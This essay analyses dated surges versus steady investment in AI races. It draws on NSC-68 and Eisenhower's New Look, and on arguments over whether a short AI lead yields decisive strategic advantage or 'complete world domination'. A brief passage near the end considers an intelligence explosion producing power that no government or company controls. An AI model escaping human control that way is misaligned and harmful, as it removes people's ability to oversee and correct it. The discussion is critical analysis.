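# Planning for Short Windows of AI Advantage or Investing Steadily

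## What a window of advantage is, and what planners must choose

A *window of advantage* is a limited period in which one actor can do something that its rivals cannot yet do or stop. Scholars of war have long debated such periods, and people now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), where a company or country may hold a capability for some months before others have it too. Planners who expect a window must decide how much to stake on it. They can concentrate money, people and political effort on the years when it seems likely to come, or they can build capacity at a pace they could sustain for decades and use the window whenever it arrives. Both approaches draw on the same budget, so planners must divide it without knowing when the window will come.

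Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has taken both sides of this choice. It wrote in a pitch deck for investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (TechCrunch, quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). If that is right, money spent before the end of 2026 is worth far more than money spent after it. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued instead for slower gains in capability, which could allow a year or two for research and testing that make the models safer (reported in Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). A lead is valuable on both views, but the later argument would use it to make time for safety work rather than to get further ahead.

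The United States faces a similar choice on a larger scale. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea of an AI arms race, the country has about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. A government in that position can assume its lead will end soon, remove regulation and push its companies as far ahead as possible. It can instead invest in power stations, training and competent public agencies, whose benefits arrive slowly and depend little on which year turns out to matter most.

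### Terms

A *window of vulnerability* is a limited period in which an actor is unusually exposed to harm or attack. A single change can open both kinds of window at once. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, his MIT lecture notes, the political scientist Van Evera treats both as effects of shifts in relative power. Germany and Russia in 1914 are among his examples. Russia was gaining on Germany, which gave Germany a passing chance to act and a growing danger. Some windows of vulnerability open without a rising rival. A hospital, for example, is exposed from the day somebody can find the flaws in its software until somebody fixes them.

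A *dated surge* concentrates effort on a particular expected period, leaving less for later years. A government that spends heavily in a good year and can spend as heavily in the next has not surged in this sense. *Steady investment* keeps effort at a level that an organisation can sustain for many years, without tying it to a particular date.

*Conversion* means turning a temporary advantage into a result that outlasts it. A defender who gets a new tool early and uses it to repair software has converted the head start, because the repairs stay in place after attackers get the same tool. *Carry-over* is the share of a surge's value that remains if the planner was wrong about the window and it comes late or never. Conversion, by contrast, concerns what happens when the planner was right. A rushed order of computer chips may convert very well but carry over badly, since the chips will be out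 of date in a few years. Trained researchers can convert badly, because there may be too little time to use them in an early window, but carry over well, because they are still there ten years later.

### Three peaks that need not coincide

People who refer to a "critical period" tend to confuse a peak in capability, a peak in risk and a peak in one actor's lead. These peaks can fall in different years, so a plan timed for one may be badly timed for the others.

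Capability and lead come apart clearly in a model by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on computing power grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. Both benefit from better chips (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (2.8 a year). The measure of performance is loss, the error a language model makes in predicting text, and the part of it that training can remove falls as a small power, α, of the computing used. At first the leader's extra money opens a gap. Later each further multiplication of computing takes a smaller amount off the leader's loss, while the improvements that everyone shares keep helping the meek developer, and the gap closes. It is widest at the time

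t = ln[ ln(h·k·i) / ln(h·k) ] / (α·ln i),

where h, k and i are the yearly growth factors for chips, algorithms and the leader's spending. With α = 0.155, the main value, the peak comes a little over three years after $1,000 was a leading budget. With 0.057, from an older scaling law, Gundlach and colleagues put it at about ten. The capability of both developers rises throughout.

It is unclear how well this theoretical model describes real developers. Gundlach and colleagues compared AI models by the price of using them and found that the gap between the best models and cheap ones on a standard knowledge test had narrowed. Their evidence on training costs was inconclusive, and they doubt that the theoretical model holds for systems that learn from their own synthetic data or by trial and error instead of by imitating human text. The theoretical model does show that a lead can peak and then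 shrink without a slowdown at the frontier.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that new technology can lower danger as well as raise it, by speeding up technical remedies and by making a society rich enough to want to pay for safety. An earlier version of the paper (2024) describes the result as a Kuznets curve, after the hump-shaped curve economists use to describe inequality or pollution as incomes grow. Under good policy, the chance of catastrophe in any one period first rises with the level of technology and then falls, so danger peaks well before capability does. The result assumes a planner who responds sensibly to danger, which is a strong assumption.

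Gan, an economist, divides the danger into two kinds, which helps with decisions about timing. *State hazard* comes from the models already running and builds up month by month. *Step hazard* comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far the frontier moves, regardless of speed. A pause in development stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard keeps accumulating. At one per cent a month, the probability of harm from state hazard reaches about 11 per cent over a year. Slower progress towards the same level therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless somebody uses the extra months to make the models safer.

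Suppose a developer's lead is widest this year, but the danger will be greatest in three years, when AI systems are stronger and rivals are close behind. If the developer uses its lead now, it gains time for safety research, but on systems that are not yet the dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if what it learns still protects against later, stronger systems. Gan includes this transfer of knowledge in his model and finds that much depends on it.

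### Five questions about any window

Very different cases become comparable once one asks the same things of each.

1. *When do the planners expect the window, and how sure are they of the date?* Specialists disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive, even after they have talked it over. In work for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked colleagues how likely human-level AI was within twenty years, relative to the fifty years after that. Following a discussion, eight estimates of the ratio still ran from 0.17 to 1.7. A plan that suits the lowest figure would look reckless or negligent at the highest.

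2. *How wide is the window?* A lead and a catch-up time are different measures of this. The *lead* is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to get level if the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose figures Gan uses, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead in AI but thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. There is no contradiction here, because a follower that works at half the leader's pace needs twelve months to cover ground that took the leader six. What matters to a planner is whether the prepared measure fits inside the relevant figure.

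3. *Can the holder convert the advantage?* Van Evera notes that windows are larger where conquest is easy, because a small edge in forces then turns into a large gain in territory. He also argues that war is likelier when resources are cumulative, meaning that control of one helps an actor to control the next. In AI the corresponding claim is that a leader's systems will speed up its own research until nobody can catch it. Amadori and colleagues trace how some writers get from there to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the premise that "temporary speed advantages translate into permanent strategic positions", on the ground that America's much larger resources have not produced a durable gap in capability.

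4. *How will rivals respond?* The actor on the losing side of a shift also has a calendar. A declining state, Van Evera argues, may reason that a war now is better than a war later. It has little cause to trust a rising power's promises, because the riser can break them once it is stronger, and it cuts negotiations short for fear of running out of time. A window that one side announces can thus make the other side act sooner.

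5. *What carries over if the date is wrong?* Part of the answer is material, such as equipment, staff and knowledge. Part of it is reputation. Cotton-Barratt warned that if work on early scenarios grows too large and conveys confidence that AI is coming soon, it may look silly when the date passes, and attention will then be harder to get for the likelier case in which AI comes later. He thought that people could guard against this. Still, a surge can leave its sponsors worse off than they were before it, which amounts to a negative carry-over.

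The first question is whether the window exists at all. Van Evera calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality", and quotes Bismarck's description of preventive war as suicide "from fear of death". He argues more broadly in *Causes of War* that, of five conditions that raise the risk of war, all but false optimism are rare today, though policymakers often believe they are present. His evidence comes from wars between states, where defence is often stronger than leaders suppose. It may transfer poorly to software, which one actor can copy or use to attack in days, so real but brief windows could be more common in AI than in the history he studied. His cases still give planners a reason to ask for evidence of a window before paying for a surge, particularly from those who would receive the money.

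### Reserves and triggers

There are two middle courses between the surge and the steady pace, and a planner can combine them. The first is to hold a *reserve*, capacity kept uncommitted so that it can go to an early window or a later one. Money is the simplest reserve because it can grow until it is needed. Experienced people are harder to keep in reserve because they want something to do and may not be available when needed. The drawback of any reserve is that its resources do no work until they are used.

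A *trigger* is an observable event, agreed in advance, that starts a prepared measure. It lets planners commit to acting on specific evidence instead of guessing when that evidence will appear. For instance, a government might decide that if independent testers find that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack, defenders immediately get access to the model and extra money for repairs. The measure has to be prepared, because a trigger with no staff or budget behind it is much the same as treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes as a common mistake in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July 2026.

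Good triggers are hard to find. Gan lists rules for pacing an AI developer and what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one, and the same difficulty applies to triggers. If a rule makes the developer do its research with older models, the regulator needs to know which model the researchers are using. That is a plain fact, but it can be a poor guide to danger. A ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe is much closer to what people care about, but somebody has to estimate that chance, and others can dispute the estimate just when the measure ought to start. Timing is a separate problem, because a sign that appears only once the window is open may leave too little time to use it.

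### An illustration: splitting a budget

A small calculation shows how the date, the stakes and the growth of money pull against each other. The numbers are invented. A planner has a budget B, puts S into a surge for an early window and keeps B − S for later. The early window comes with probability p, and if it does come, effort in it counts a times as much as ordinary effort. If it does not, the later period is the one that matters, and by then the money kept back has grown by a factor g. Results rise with the square root of spending, so four times the money achieves twice as much. The planner maximises

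p·a·√S + (1 − p)·√(g(B − S)).

At the best split, moving one more unit from either side to the other gains nothing. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

S/(B − S) = (p·a)² / ((1 − p)²·g).

Take B = 100 and g = 2. If the early window has a probability of 0.2 and no special importance (p = 0.2, a = 1), the surge should get about 3. If effort in the window counts three times as much (a = 3), the surge should get about 22. If effort counts the same in both periods but the window has a probability of 0.5, the surge should get about 33. So even a fairly improbable window can justify a substantial surge when the stakes are high, though in none of these cases should the planner spend most of the budget on it. With p = 0.2 and a = 3, the best split has an expected value of 12.8, compared with 11.3 for saving everything for later and 6.0 for spending everything on the early window.

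In the formula above, a unit put into the surge is wasted if the early window fails to come. Suppose instead that some of its value carries over, so that each unit still does the work of c units in the later period. The second term then becomes (1 − p)·√(g(B − S) + cS). Each unit moved into the surge now reduces the later period's resources by g − c units instead of g, so it makes sense to put more into the surge.

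| Chance of early window (p) | Weight of early effort (a) | Best surge, no carry-over | Best surge, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33 | 53 |

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a real example of carry-over. Work aimed at an early date also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if the date slips. The note also helps estimate g. The effective altruism community, which funds much work on AI safety, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, which doubles resources in roughly three to seven years. A planner whose "later" is twenty years away should therefore use a g much larger than 2, and would surge less.

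The square root makes the first few units on either side extremely valuable, so the best surge is never zero. A real programme may have a minimum size, and 3 units out of 100 could fall below it and achieve nothing. Cotton-Barratt, whose comparison of early and late scenarios has much the same structure, let the chance of success rise with the logarithm of total effort, including everybody else's. He used median guesses from his colleagues that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that work on it today was 1.5 times as relevant, and that ten times as many resources would eventually go to the later problem. On these guesses, extra effort was worth about three times as much on the early problem. When he then assumed that work done today attracts further work in proportion, effort on the later problem came out about 1.5 times as valuable. Both results use the same guess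 about the date, but they assume different effects of today's effort on later effort.

The budget model also leaves out learning. Its planner divides the money once, without knowing which window is coming, and never revises the decision. If a perfect trigger revealed the coming window in time, the planner could put the whole budget into the right one. With p = 0.2 and a = 3, the expected value would then rise by about a third, from 12.8 to 17.3. Real warnings are late and ambiguous, so this gain is the most a trigger could add in this example.

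It is also an upper limit because money takes time to turn into useful work. Forethought expects that if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than funds, because it is hard to find projects that could make good use of tens of billions of dollars at short notice. If the planner with the perfect trigger could spend only 30 of the 100 units before the early window closed, the expected value would fall back to 14.6. A sensible plan therefore puts some of the money into the organisations that would have to do the spending, well before any trigger.

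The model's most serious omission is rivals. It assumes that p and a are independent of the planner's actions, like the odds of a flood, but in a contest they depend partly on what the planner does. A leader who surges may prompt a rival to surge too, in which case the leader has spent the same money but effort in the window counts for less than planned. Van Evera observes that a first-move advantage for one side gives the other a reason to move before it. He also lists windows among the effects of arms races, so a surge can help bring about the dangerous period it was meant to address.

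## American defence planning for 1954 and Eisenhower's long haul

In 1950 American planners began to press for rearmament against a danger they expected to become acute in 1954. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower stopped planning for a particular date and chose a defence programme he thought the country could keep up indefinitely. Both policies were aimed at the same rival, so they come fairly close to a direct comparison between a dated surge and steady investment, although the Korean War complicates it.

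### How 1954 became the critical year

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, three years earlier than Americans had predicted, according to news accounts of the time. In January 1950 President Harry Truman told his Secretaries of State and Defense to re-examine national strategy in light of Soviet nuclear weapons. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's planning staff, led the drafting of their answer, a secret paper known as NSC-68 that reached Truman in April. Drew's *NSC-68* (1994) reprints the paper with the documents that followed and lectures in which Nitze looked back on it.

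Nitze's group based the date on estimates by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by mid-1950, 45 to 90 by mid-1952, 70 to 135 by mid-1953 and 200 by mid-1954. For planning purposes, the group assumed that 40 to 60 per cent of the bombs sent would hit their targets. At that rate, about 100 of 200 bombs would hit the United States, enough to damage it seriously, so the drafters called the day Moscow would have 200 a critical date.

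The assumed hit rate alone spreads the critical date over more than a year. At 60 per cent, the Soviet Union would need 167 bombs to put a hundred on target, and by the CIA's figures it would have that many between the end of 1953 and the spring of 1954. At 40 per cent, it would need 250 and would not have them until late 1954 or the spring of 1955. Nitze's group also warned that undiscovered Soviet plants would bring the date forward and that production troubles would push it back.

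The forecast of bomb numbers was reasonably close, as later estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 150 in 1954. The figures for the Soviet army were less accurate. Nitze recalled that the CIA had credited it with some 175 combat-ready divisions, but only a third turned out to be at full strength and another third were little more than skeleton units.

To establish a window of vulnerability, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* needed an argument about surprise as well as a count of bombs. It held that, for the moment, the American ability to strike back deterred an attack. Once Soviet leaders believed that a surprise blow could cancel American superiority, they might be tempted to deliver one, and two large arsenals facing each other could incite war instead of deterring it. The danger therefore depended on how much of the American force would survive the first strike, and on the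 defences around it. *NSC 68* assumed no better defences than the government had already programmed.

Nitze complained in 1993 that people had misread NSC 68 as predicting war in 1954. He said his group had warned that the danger would increase by then if the United States did nothing, and had not thought that Moscow had a timetable. The text supports his account, since it discusses pushing the date into the future by acting promptly and calls for a programme that the country could sustain for as long as necessary. The extracts in Teaching American History's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)* also call for keeping military means within what the country could sustain "over the long pull", so Eisenhower's approach differed less from NSC 68 than he later suggested.

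The best-informed critics inside the government were Charles Bohlen and George Kennan, the State Department's leading specialists on the Soviet Union. They disputed the motive attributed to Moscow, not the projected size of the Soviet arsenal. Bohlen held that Soviet leaders cared first about their power at home, then about their satellite states, and only third about spreading communism further. On that view, little would follow from Moscow acquiring 200 bombs on schedule. Nitze changed some wording but never satisfied the two men.

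### What the build-up owed to Korea

Before the Korean War, there was no prospect of funding anything like NSC-68. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson had promised Truman a military budget of about $13 billion, and Truman had spoken in 1948 of cutting it to between $5 billion and $7 billion. Nitze recalled that senior officers were so used to the ceiling that they could not imagine an increase of more than $5 billion. His own estimate was $40 billion a year for four or five years. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, kept all such figures out of the paper so that policy would be debated before cost.

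Nitze had a case that the country could afford it. The United States was devoting about 22 per cent of its output to the military, foreign aid and investment, of which the military took only 6 per cent. In an emergency it could put more than half its output into the three, as it had in the Second World War. The Soviet Union already devoted about 40 per cent of its resources to the military and investment and could reach perhaps 50 per cent, so it had much less room for a surge. Leon Keyserling, acting chairman of Truman's economic advisers, agreed that $40 billion was sustainable if the government raised taxes and controlled scarce materials.

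Truman sent NSC-68 back in April with a request for costs, and he had still not approved it when North Korea attacked the South in June, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* points out. Until then, it had looked likely to be forgotten, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. Truman accepted its conclusions on 30 September. After Chinese troops entered the war in November, the Defense Secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, decided to speed up the whole programme by two years.

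Teaching American History puts the military request at under $13 billion in the spring of 1950 and over $60 billion in 1951. Requests run ahead of spending because ships and aircraft take years to build. The federal government's historical tables, which use a wide definition of national defence, show spending of about $14 billion in fiscal 1950, $53 billion in 1953 and $43 billion in both 1955 and 1956. Spending fell by about a fifth after the Korean armistice of July 1953, then levelled off at roughly three times the fiscal 1950 figure.

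It is hard to credit NSC-68 with the jump in spending, because Nitze's paper had been in the White House for more than two months without producing a budget, and the money came after the invasion of South Korea. According to Nitze, most of the increase went into the size and readiness of conventional forces in general. The programme also put American troops in Europe and turned the North Atlantic Treaty from a promise into an organisation with a command that could fight. None of that was needed to hold a line in Korea. The war seems to explain the timing and much of the scale of the surge, and NSC-68 a good part of its content. It is harder to say how much each contributed to keeping spending high afterwards, because the invasion had also persuaded people in Washington that the threat NSC-68 described was real.

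Much of what these purchases provided, including the alliance and its command, was still in place after 1954 passed without an attack. It also had to be paid for every year, and Eisenhower's objection began with that annual cost.

### Eisenhower gives up the date

Truman's last budget, sent to Congress in January 1953, estimated military spending of $45.5 billion for fiscal 1954, the year beginning in July 1953. Eisenhower had campaigned against what he called "stop-and-start planning" and promised both security and solvency. His budget director, Joseph Dodge, proposed deep, immediate cuts. Watson (1998), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954*, follows what happened next through the Chiefs' own records.

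The Army replied that under Dodge's figures it would shrink from 20 divisions to 12 by fiscal 1955. The Air Force, which had 98 wings (its main fighting units) and was building towards 143, would fall to 79. The Chiefs warned of "a grave threat to the survival of our allies". In April, Eisenhower's National Security Council gave up on balancing the budget by 1955 and settled on gentler cuts.

| Fiscal year | Cost of the inherited force goals | Dodge's proposal | Plan of April 1953 |
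|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | $45bn | $41.2bn | $43.2bn |
| 1955 | $45bn | $34.6bn | $40bn |
| 1956 | $45bn | none given | $35bn |
| Each later year | $40bn | none given | $33bn |

The new directive, NSC 149/2, removed target dates from the military programme and tied it to a "floating" D-day, the hypothetical day on which war begins. Explaining the change to reporters on 30 April, Eisenhower said, "Defense is not a matter of maximum strength for a single date," and dismissed the dates in earlier plans as theoretical. He thought the country needed adequate protection for as long as other powers' actions and apparent purposes required it.

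Part of Eisenhower's case was that nobody knew the date. Recent events supported him, since the first Soviet atomic bomb and the invasion of South Korea had both taken Washington by surprise. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a thermonuclear device, again sooner than Americans had expected.

Military strength built for one date also decays. The table shows that the inherited goals would have cost $40 billion a year indefinitely once the services had reached them. If the government could not keep paying, its forces would run down just after their peak, and equipment bought in a hurry would all age at once. The Council therefore decided to rely less on stockpiled weapons for a major war and more on factories that could produce them. Factories have more carry-over if the war comes late, because they can switch to newer designs while stored weapons become outdated.

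Eisenhower's most personal reason was economic. He told Congress in February 1953 that piling up arms without regard to economic capacity would defend the country against one kind of disaster "by inviting another". NSC 153/1, a policy statement he approved in June, named two main threats to American values and institutions: Soviet power and the economic damage that a long effort to oppose it could do. He feared more than inflation and deficits. *A New Look for National Security*, a history of his policymaking, reports his warning that a free people asked to give too much for too long would need more and more controls, until it became a "garrison state". Nitze thought this view far too timid. His biography, *America's Cold Warrior*, notes that he believed Americans could pay much more in taxes to guarantee their survival. He blamed later inflation on Truman's choice to borrow instead.

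It is difficult to say who was right about the economy. The US defence budget stayed at several times its early 1950 level for the rest of the decade, and the country did not become a garrison state. But Eisenhower was worried about a larger burden, and he was one of the reasons the budget did not grow further.

### Where the savings came from

The first cuts did not depend on nuclear weapons. Most of the reduction in new money for fiscal 1954 came from the Air Force, whose share fell from $16.8 billion to $11.7 billion, while the Army's rose to meet needs in Korea. The administration slowed an expansion, trimmed manpower by about four per cent and hoped to save a billion dollars a year by cutting duplication and overhead. To get the defence budget down to $33 billion and keep it there, the administration needed a cheaper way to deter a large war.

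In the summer of 1953 Eisenhower had three teams argue for rival strategies, an exercise known as Project Solarium after the White House room where it began. The first team defended containment, the existing policy of blocking Soviet expansion. The second proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and treating any advance across it as the start of a general war. The third proposed breaking up the bloc through political and covert pressure, which would have cost an estimated $60 billion a year at first. Eisenhower largely kept containment and looked for ways to reduce its cost.

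The new Joint Chiefs supplied one in August, in a report they wrote aboard the navy yacht *Sequoia*. They recommended adopting a clear policy on using atomic weapons, giving first priority to defending the American continent and being able to retaliate, and keeping fewer troops abroad. Admiral Arthur Radford, their chairman, said this would bring substantial savings in time. A majority of the Chiefs added that they would have recommended it even if money had not been a concern, because they thought American forces were overextended.

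In October the Council approved a new basic policy, soon known as the New Look, under which the United States would in a war consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Britain had made a similar choice in 1952, also under financial pressure. In January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles described the aim as the greatest deterrent at a bearable cost, with "massive retaliatory power" backing the local defences of America's allies.

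Critics replied that a threat of this kind fits only a large war. Admiral Robert Carney, the head of the Navy, told the Council that he did not believe air and naval forces alone were enough to deter. Eisenhower himself gave the critics some support when he told the Chiefs to count on nuclear weapons in a general war but not to plan on using them in "minor affairs", where the Army expected to be short of men. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief, fought the cuts until he retired in 1955. His successor, Maxwell Taylor, argued publicly in 1959 for a range of forces that would give a president options between nuclear war and retreat.

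Dulles answered that the policy did not mean turning every local war into a world war, and that allies would provide much of the manpower on the ground. This division of labour was reasonable where the allies had armies, but less convincing elsewhere. Nitze's group had identified a deeper problem in 1950, when it concluded that the net benefit of American nuclear forces would decline towards zero as the Soviet arsenal grew. The New Look kept budgets steady, but it depended on a temporary lead. As the Soviet Union added bombs and bombers each year, an American threat to answer a small attack with a nuclear one became harder to believe.

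### Striking while the lead lasted

While officials feared 1954, the United States had a window of advantage of its own. In June 1950 it had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets. Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way missions. Some people in or near the government concluded that the United States should use its superiority, through war or the threat of war, before it faded.

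Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote soon after the war that a realistic United States would destroy any atomic plants that an unfriendly country began to build. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that Americans should be ready to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Major General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. Truman's administration disowned the speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

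The idea of preventive war outlasted Truman's presidency. In September 1953 Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum to Dulles whether, if the arms race became unbearable, the United States might have a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment it could choose. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious menace. Ridgway objected that this would betray the country's principles. The basic security policy that Eisenhower approved in January 1955 ruled out preventive war and acts meant to provoke one.

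Moral revulsion and public opinion were part of the reason. The National Security Council had accepted in 1950 that the country could go to war only in response to aggression so plain that the overwhelming majority of Americans would support the use of force. Officials also doubted that the advantage would produce lasting gains. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs had concluded that even the atomic bombing of seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win a war. Nitze's group thought that even a fully successful blow might neither make Moscow ask for terms nor keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. If the United States did eventually win, the group expected a similar regime to reappear before long unless something had changed in the contest of ideas.

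After the Solarium presentations, Eisenhower said that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, and asked what Americans would do with Russia if they won. Even the boldest of the three Solarium teams, which wanted to break up the Soviet bloc, rejected both preventive war and an ultimatum.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that this formal rejection hides how much the shifting balance mattered. A wasting asset loses value over time whether or not its owner uses it, and Trachtenberg found that American officials thought of nuclear superiority this way throughout the period. He read NSC-68 as a plan to rebuild the strength needed for a more forceful policy, as well as a defensive measure. On his account, the sense of a window shaped American behaviour in Korea. Washington was very cautious in the winter of 1950–51, when it felt unready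 for a wider war, and became more willing to threaten escalation by 1953, after the build-up had strengthened its forces. Fears about the future balance could thus affect how much risk a government took, even though it never decided to strike first.

NSC-68 recommended a third use of the lead, between striking and waiting. It described American atomic superiority as an opportunity to launch a build-up, since that superiority would hold off an attack for a few years while the United States and its allies created the conventional forces they lacked. This was a modest form of conversion. It did not require defeating the Soviet Union, and Western Europe still had the resulting forces after the nuclear lead had shrunk.

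Nitze later learned that the Soviet Union had begun developing a hydrogen bomb three months before Truman authorised faster work on the American one in January 1950. An American delay would therefore not have prevented that part of the arms race, though it is less clear how far the American build-up after Korea encouraged Soviet rearmament.

### The missile gap

Eisenhower had to defend his long haul against one more warning of danger by a specific year. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* recounts that the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in 1957, and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev soon boasted about it. The launch of the satellite Sputnik that October showed everyone that the rockets worked. In November, a committee that Eisenhower had appointed under the lawyer Rowan Gaither warned that American bombers might be almost completely exposed to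 a missile attack by 1959. Nitze helped write the committee's report.

Much as in 1950, analysts estimated what Soviet factories could produce and derived the date from that estimate. In 1957 and 1958, intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, far more than the United States expected to have. John Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Eisenhower sped up American missile programmes and moved bombers to more bases, but he refused the much larger programme his critics wanted, and defence spending rose only from about $45 billion in fiscal 1957 to about $50 billion in 1961. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown no large missile deployment, but the planes had covered only part of Soviet territory, and Eisenhower could not discuss the photographs in public.

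American reconnaissance satellites returned their first film in August 1960, and within about a year they had photographed much more of the Soviet Union. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which meant the missile gap was in America's favour. In 1954 the Soviet Union had come reasonably close to the forecast number of bombs and had not attacked. This time it had far fewer missiles than forecast, because Soviet planners had put only a handful of the clumsy first missile into service while they worked on better ones. Both times, American planners had treated a forecast of what the Soviet Union could build as a forecast of what it would do.

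Some of the money would have been well spent in any case. Dispersed bombers and missiles that can survive a first strike are useful whichever year an attack might come. They also reduce the temptation to attack by surprise, which had made 1954 seem dangerous. Extra missiles bought only to match an imagined Soviet force are harder to justify on those grounds, but Kennedy still enlarged the missile programme in 1961.

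Several conditions in this history were specific to its time. Before satellites, American analysts had to infer a closed country's arsenal from the plants they knew about. Later, a few rolls of satellite film could settle the question because missile launchers are large, fixed and countable. The government owned the weapons behind its lead and could decide by itself whether to threaten their use. The American economy also had a great deal to spare, as personal consumption had risen by about a fifth between 1939 and 1944 despite the war. And Eisenhower could save on soldiers because nuclear weapons, a cheaper substitute, were already in production and the United States was well ahead in them. Without that substitute, he would have found it much harder to get around the Chiefs' warning about 12 divisions and 79 wings.

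## Can a short AI lead be made to last?

The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons throughout the early 1950s, but its leaders never found an acceptable way to turn that lead into lasting dominance. Having atomic bombs also did little to speed up the design of new ones. Some writers expect a lead in AI to be different, because AI systems could take over the research that produces their successors. Whoever had such systems first might pull further ahead every month, and a lead that looks trivial now could decide who holds power for decades.

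Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dario Amodei made it more guardedly in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), where he wrote that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amadori and colleagues quote both men in describing what they call the dominance doctrine.

### From a lead of months to dominance

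The argument starts with AI research. While people do most of this work, their number and ability limit how fast AI improves. If AI systems did it, each better system would help develop the next one faster. Computing power and energy would still limit progress, but the systems might ease those limits too by designing faster chips.

The leader would have the best systems and so do the fastest research, which would extend its lead. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months could separate systems of roughly human ability from systems far beyond it.

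The leader must then turn better AI into power over its rivals. Aschenbrenner expected superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thought the advantage would be decisive even against a nuclear-armed state. That would make it a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as one that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination".

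The holder of such an advantage could use force, or the threat of it, to shut down every other AI programme. Aschenbrenner preferred a bargain in which the United States, once it was clearly going to win, would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting limits on the spread of the technology. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), hoped for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Neither proposal assumes that victory is certain, and Aschenbrenner described China as a formidable adversary.

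Any of these steps could fail while the others held. AI might speed up research without widening the gap, if followers soon got the same speed-up. A widening gap might make the leader rich without giving it the means to disarm anyone.

### How large a lead dominance would need

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) concentrate on the last step. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI agents at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field, and they picture progress as a series of capability levels. People who favour a race seem to assume that at some level the leader can dominate anyone one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that dominance requires a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15. Arriving first would then be worth much less, because the leader would also have to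 stay far enough ahead.

They give several reasons why such a gap would be hard to open. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies, doubt that states can turn AI into military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Miles Brundage and a co-author argue that diminishing returns from data and computing power make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up. A follower can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique known as distillation.

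Followers can also catch up by theft. Security specialists use a five-level scale, and a company at the top level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum placed AI companies at level two or three in 2025 and thought that no quick fix would get them to four or five within months. A state that steals a leading model's parameters closes the technology gap immediately, provided it has people who can use and improve the model. It still needs enough computers to run the model widely, so theft helps a follower less if it is short of hardware. Rivals who could neither copy nor steal might turn to sabotage or military attack.

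They also consider whether an intelligence explosion might open the gap anyway. A leader must control its systems to dominate anyone with them, and very fast progress makes losing control more likely. An explosion could therefore produce overwhelming power that no government or company controls. This is a strong objection to plans that pursue speed for its own sake, but a weaker one if the leader could slow down at the dangerous stage without losing its lead.

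Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case in a set of payoffs for two rivals, A and B. They use the numbers to rank outcomes, not to measure them. A's payoffs change as they add their objections:

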